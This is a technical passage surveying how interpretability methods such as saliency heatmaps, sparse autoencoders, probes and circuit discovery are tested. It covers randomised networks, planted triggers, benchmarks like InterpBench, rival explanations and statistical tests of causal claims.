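
### Tuning a heatmap to its own test

A researcher can fit a heatmap to a test in the same way. RISE and the heatmap that Yeh and colleagues fitted to their perturbations had a milder form of this advantage. For the invented review "Never dull, charming", heatmaps A and B had deletion areas of 0.525 and 0.675, where lower is better. Trying all six rankings of the three words shows that the best is "never", "charming", "dull". Deleting the words in that order changes the probability of a positive review from 0.95 to 0.40, then 0.05, then 0.50, for an area of 0.392. The area is low because the probability drops to 0.05 when only "dull" remains. This heatmap ranks "dull" last, although deleting that word from the full review lowers the probability by 0.50, compared with 0.15 for "charming".

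Here too, deleting some of the words has more effect than deleting all of them. Deleting "never" and "charming" lowers the probability by 0.90, but deleting all three words lowers it by only 0.45, because deleting "dull" raises it again. The three changes sum exactly to the total effect (0.55 + 0.35 − 0.45 = 0.45), whereas the effects of perpendicular directions add up only approximately. The excess is legitimate in this case, because "dull" does count against the review once "never" is gone, but the deletion area does not show this.

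Researchers can learn a DAS direction from some prompts and test it on others, which isn't possible for a heatmap fitted to a single input. This test catches directions that work only for the names or facts they were learned from, but not a bias that works equally well on every prompt. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests on new sentence templates, DAS still exceeded the whole state in all 13 models where they ran the two-name version of the indirect-object task. DAS also allows far more freedom than tuning a heatmap to the deletion score, which can change only the order in which words are removed. A learned direction can write values into the network that no input would produce.

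## Random networks, planted mechanisms and rival explanations

A flexible method can find an explanation that passes its test even in a network with nothing to explain, as non-linear alignment maps do on untrained language models. A researcher can guard against this by running the method on a network with random weights, where it should find nothing, or on one built around a known mechanism, which it should find. The researcher can also search for rival explanations that score just as well.

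### Heatmaps of randomised networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomised the weights of trained image classifiers layer by layer, from the output back to the input. After each step, they made a new heatmap and compared it with the trained classifier's heatmap. If a heatmap reflects what the network has learned, it should change.

They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the training labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

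| Method | Randomised weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Changes, but still marks most of the digit |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change | – |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Signs change, outline remains | Signs change, outline remains |

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient map but discards negative values whenever the gradient passes back through a ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM heatmap. Both methods failed the test with random weights, and their heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector.

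The methods in the bottom row are harder to judge because they multiply by the input. Suppose an image has eight pixels, four black and four belonging to a digit. With a black baseline, the black pixels score zero whatever the weights are.

| Pixel | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Four black pixels | 0 | 0 |
| First digit pixel | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second digit pixel | −0.5 | 0.5 |
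| Third digit pixel | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Fourth digit pixel | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The rank correlation between the two heatmaps is −0.16 with the signs and 0.97 without them, because both maps then rank the black pixels last. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same contrast in a large classifier. The correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but a person could still make out the bird in the heatmap after they had randomised many more layers.

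In 2021, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* raised doubts about the test. Every method tested that leaves the gradient rule unchanged responded to random weights, but the result depended on how the experimenters randomised them. The paper suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth, which would make the gradients noisier. A heatmap could then change because of the noise rather than because it tracks anything the network learned.

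The test can also be too strict. When only the top layers are randomized, the lower layers still detect the edges and textures they learned, and the output may still depend mainly on the bird. In that case, a faithful heatmap would still highlight the bird.

Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that a heatmap is faithful, since a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore claims too much when it treats low similarity after randomisation as a sign that its heatmaps show what the model detects. Low similarity shows that the heatmaps depend on the weights, but they could still misrepresent the computation. Failing the test is more informative, because if guided backpropagation produces the same heatmap for a random network, that heatmap can't help debug the trained one. The fixed heatmap that got the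 best possible ROAR score would also fail, since it doesn't depend on the weights.

### Readable features in random transformers

Circuits built from learned features face a similar problem, because the features may be easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of these models. One version used the weights from before training. Another had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and a third also had new random weights but kept the trained word embeddings.

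The features were scored automatically by having a language model read passages in which a feature is active and write a description of it. The model then uses the description to judge whether the right tokens are marked in a set of passages. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more clearly in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell to about the level of guessing. The random networks apparently yield readable features because they preserve information about which token they received.

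Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens, and this did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In random models it tended to stay low. Heap and colleagues caution that entropy does not measure abstractness directly.

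They also acknowledge that the autoencoders may be describing the random networks correctly, since even a random network can preserve sparse structure in its input. But the automatic score only measures whether a description predicts when a feature is active, not whether the network uses the feature.

The usual circuit scores do test this, and a random network is less likely to get a misleadingly good score on them. A randomised GPT-2 does not favour Mary over John, so its logit difference is about the same with or without everything ablated, and computing the normalised score would mean dividing by almost zero. Heap and colleagues found that a comparable score for autoencoders, based on how much replacing activations harms the model's predictions, makes sense only for the trained models. Circuit researchers can still randomise one part of a working model. Makelov and colleagues randomised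 an MLP layer and still found a direction that changed the answer.

### Testing against a hundred random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested very many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

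The researcher runs the same method on the trained network and on $B$ random ones, and records how well each resulting explanation fits its own network. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the fit for the trained network and $T_b$ the fit for random network $b$, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

Comparing an explanation's fit with the fits from 20 random networks gives a p-value of at least 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 random networks, the minimum is 0.0099. The fit can be the correlation between a heatmap's scores and measured effects, or the match between a circuit and its model.

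The paper demonstrates the test on probes, with 100 random networks each time. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because word embeddings already contain much of it and random layers pass it on.

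A third experiment tried to read the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia's activations. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained layers instead raised the figure slightly, and by the last layers the difference between the trained and random networks was well beyond chance. Someone who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

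Instead of randomising the whole network, a researcher can randomise one block of layers to test whether that block matters. Comparing against a partly trained network can show whether a result depends on the later stages of training.

### Finding a planted trigger

To test heatmaps, researchers plant a mechanism in an image classifier by training it to give a chosen class whenever a small patch, called a trigger, appears in the picture. A faithful heatmap of a picture containing the trigger should highlight it.

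Researchers have run 16 heatmap methods from the Captum software library on images of this kind. They compared each heatmap with a map that had 1 at every trigger pixel and 0 elsewhere, and took the average difference per pixel. They scored an edge detector and a blank map of zeros the same way. Most methods usually beat the edge detector, but all except occlusion, a simple technique from 2013, nearly always did worse than the blank map.

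This sounds damning, but the measure punishes faint scores spread over a large area. Suppose the trigger covers 4 per cent of the image, so the blank map has an average difference of 0.04. A heatmap gives a score of 1 to half of the trigger, 0 to the other half and 0.05 to the rest of the image. Its difference is

$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.96 \times 0.05 = 0.068$$

so it loses to the blank map, although anyone could find the trigger by looking at its brightest pixels. The network may also need only part of the trigger, in which case a faithful heatmap would leave the rest dark. On the other hand, the blank map is easy to beat. A heatmap with a single bright pixel on the trigger and zeros everywhere else would do it. The result shows that most of the methods give some credit to many irrelevant pixels, which matters if somebody wants to use the scores as numbers. It says less about whether they would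 help a person notice the trigger.

### Building networks around a known circuit

For circuits, *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers with known mechanisms. A compiler can already turn a program into a transformer, as with X-Proportion, but most of the weights in a compiled network are zero, so it is a poor stand-in for a trained one. Gupta and colleagues therefore train new networks to work internally like the compiled ones.

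They first decide which heads and MLP layers will carry out each step of the program. During training they swap activations between a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, make the matching swap in the compiled model, and penalise the difference between the two outputs:

$$\sum_{b,s} \ell\Big(H_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\Big)$$

Here $H$ is the compiled model, $N$ the new network, $V$ a step in the program, $\Pi(V)$ the components that should carry out that step, and $\ell$ the penalty. This makes interchange intervention accuracy a training target instead of a test.

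An example adapted from theirs shows why this is not enough. A network is meant to compute $3x + 2$ in component $A$ alone. $A$ does output $3x + 2$, but $B$ outputs $x$ and $C$ outputs $-x$, and the network adds all three.

| What the experimenter swaps, with $x = 1$ as base and $x = 5$ as source | Output | Output if only $A$ mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 + 1 − 1 = 5 | 5 |
| $A$ | 17 + 1 − 1 = 17 | 17 |
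| $B$ | 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 | 5 |

Training that swaps only $A$ would never discover that $B$ affects the output. Gupta and colleagues add a penalty for this, by also swapping components $U$ that have no assigned step and requiring the network to keep giving the correct output $y_b$ for the base input:

$$\sum_{b,s} \ell\Big(y_b,\; N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\Big)$$

Training continued until both kinds of swap worked on every example in a validation set. Of the 86 networks, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit for identifying indirect objects.

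Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare methods for finding circuits, measuring how reliably each method ranked the true circuit's edges above other edges. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them. A version of subnetwork probing that selects edges instead of whole components came a close third. The original version, which learns which components to keep, did clearly worse than ACDC, although earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand had shown little difference between the two. Plain EAP did poorly.

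Even with planted circuits, the correct answer depends on the type of ablation. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with averages or with values from other inputs, only the circuit's components affected the output. When they used zeros, other components did too, because training had made those components' contributions constant without removing them, and a network can rely on a constant contribution. They concede that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but note that researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. X-Proportion has two correct circuits for the same reason.

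The networks are tiny, and each performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues regard the benchmark as a worst case and argue that a method that fails on it will not give faithful results for large models. This argument is doubtful for gradient methods. The gradients in these networks were very small, perhaps because training continued until every swap worked, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that the small gradients hurt plain EAP. Networks trained in the ordinary way may not have this problem.

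### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even when a method finds a planted circuit, other circuits might have passed the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such rivals in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then tested every possible circuit in it, each time removing all other neurons and connections, and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

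Each of these circuits also has many readings. Interpreting a neuron as a logic gate requires deciding which activations count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. With a threshold of 0.2 the neuron is an OR gate, and with a threshold of 0.6 it is an AND gate. When a circuit involves several such choices, the number of possible readings multiplies. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

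Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, as researchers do in causal abstraction. They started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100 per cent, including at least one for each algorithm.

The numbers grew quickly with the size of the network:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Median number of circuit readings | Median number of perfect mappings |
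|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. The counts of readings are lower bounds because the search skipped the largest circuits.

Some of the rival explanations barely differ, however. Méloux and colleagues list the formulas that perfectly fit one network. In one formula, the output is 1 if "not both" and "at least one" are true. In another, it is 1 unless "both" or "neither" is true. These mean the same thing and use the same neurons, with 0 and 1 exchanged. Other formulas differ in substance, for example in which neuron carries "at least one".

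XOR is also an easy test because it has only four possible inputs, which give a circuit few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But even on a harder task, distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers of a network alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

They also found multiple explanations in random networks that happened to compute a logic gate without training. This is less troubling than finding a readable feature in a random language model, because a network that computes a gate must have some mechanism for doing so, whatever the origin of its weights. The problem is again that the criteria accept too many explanations.

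### Too little evidence or too many causes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes rival explanations to underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification means that several explanations fit the available evidence equally well, and it mainly affects heatmaps, probes and sparse autoencoders. An attacker can alter an image so that the heatmap changes completely while the classifier's output stays the same, which suggests that the output does not determine the heatmap. Overdetermination means that the network actually contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour, and it mainly affects ablation, circuit discovery and patching.

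Restricting the type of explanation, for instance by limiting a probe's complexity, reduces underspecification. For overdetermination, the paper recommends richer interventions, and it illustrates this with an OR gate that reads $A$ and $B$, two copies of the same input $X$. Each circuit in the table fixes at 0 any copy it omits.

| Proposed circuit | Errors on ordinary inputs | Prediction for $X = 0$ with $A$ set to 1 | Prediction for $X = 0$ with $B$ set to 1 |
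|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | None | 1 | 0 |
| $B$ | None | 0 | 1 |
| $A$ and $B$ | None | 1 | 1 |
| The network itself | – | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary inputs cannot distinguish the three circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit does not help, because $A$ and $B$ are equally small and swapping them leaves the network unchanged. Setting each copy to 1 in turn rules out every circuit except the one that contains both copies. In a large network, researchers rarely know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

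The division between the two families is not strict. Two redundant pixels can overdetermine a classifier's output, and a causal method can be underspecified, as the failure of non-linear alignment maps shows. Restricting the maps reduces this underspecification.

The paper's general definition covers both families. An explanation $e$ predicts the answers to questions $q$ about a network, such as what the output will be after a given intervention. Its error is

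$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{true answer to } q,\ \text{answer predicted by } e)\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of questions and $D$ measures the size of a mistake. IIA is 1 minus this error when the questions are interchange interventions and every wrong answer counts equally. Infidelity has the same form, with the removal of input features as the questions and the squared gap as $D$. If several explanations share the lowest error, the paper recommends reporting all of them, or at least stating that the evidence does not decide between them. Adding questions can eliminate explanations that had answered everything correctly so far, but it can never add new ones.

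### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria for circuits into formal statistical tests: how well the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is free of unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. The synthetic circuits, which researchers had hard-coded into a model, fitted the ideal, while those discovered in transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

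What a pass means depends on the test's null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data contradict it. In the comparison with random networks, the null hypothesis is that the explanation fits no better than chance structure would, so a small experiment makes passing harder. If the null hypothesis is that a circuit performs as well as the full model, a small experiment makes passing easier.

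Suppose the circuit outperforms the model on 6 of 10 prompts. This is consistent with a fair coin (p = 0.75), so the test finds no difference. If it does so on 600 of 1,000 prompts, chance almost certainly doesn't explain the result, and the circuit fails the test. With enough prompts, a test for an exact match would reject almost any useful approximation.

### What a passed test allows one to say

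Lin and Liu's position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (May 2026) examines how researchers move from test results to causal claims. Identification assumptions are the conditions under which a result would support one causal explanation over its rivals. For the indirect-object circuit, researchers would have to assume that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching does not activate dormant ones, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour.

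Lin and Liu picked ten well-known papers. None had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three more partly did so. Two people reviewed a larger sample of 30 papers and also found no dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 of those papers used a score in this way, depending on how the reviewers' disagreements are settled.

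The larger audit is weak evidence because the two people read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which cannot show whether a paper has such a section. One person coded the ten papers, and at least one judgement is questionable. Lin and Liu recorded no test in Wang and colleagues' paper that could have counted against its claims, but the completeness test was one, and the circuit failed it badly on some subsets of heads. It is still reasonable to ask authors, as Lin and Liu do, to state whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed.

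Three months earlier, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues had published a pilot study of the language in such papers, in the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They sorted methods and claims into three levels. The lowest covers associations, such as those a probe finds between activations and a concept. The second covers the effects of interventions such as patching. The highest covers what would have happened on a particular input, along with claims of necessity and uniqueness. They checked whether each claim was at a higher level than the method behind it.

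Of 185 claims from 50 papers, 53.5 per cent were stronger than their evidence supported. Typically, a paper patched some components and then wrote of "the circuit", as if there were only one, or trained a probe and concluded that the model "encodes" something.

This figure depends heavily on the annotator. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main annotations under human supervision. When seven models labelled the same claims with a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34 to 66 per cent, with Opus at 42. The rules are also not entirely consistent. The instructions for annotators place "encodes" at the highest level, while the paper's checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as an example of a mere association. Joshi and colleagues say that the study measures how readers could misunderstand the wording and does not show that the findings are unreliable.

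One pragmatic reply is that if an explanation lets people predict and control a model, it may not matter that other explanations would do equally well. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously, and they read Wu and colleagues' defence of DAS as a version of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also judges explanations by their usefulness, but it still requires comparison with random networks, because a benchmark of usefulness can produce false positives too.

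The pragmatic reply works best when an explanation is used for a task similar to the test. An engineer who knew only circuit $A$ could predict the two-copy network's behaviour on ordinary inputs but could not switch it off, and the backup heads in GPT-2 small pose the same problem. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that success on test tasks justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would do equally well on the test but fail elsewhere. They cite probes that stop working on new kinds of data and edits to a model's knowledge whose effects disappear when someone rephrases the question.

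In the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that prediction and control are necessary but not sufficient signs of understanding how training produces a model's behaviour. Someone could predict a property of the next model by fitting a curve to earlier ones, without knowing what causes it. They also note that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. A circuit from GPT-2 small may therefore be useful for controlling that model but give little reason to expect the same components in a larger model, or in one trained from a different random start.
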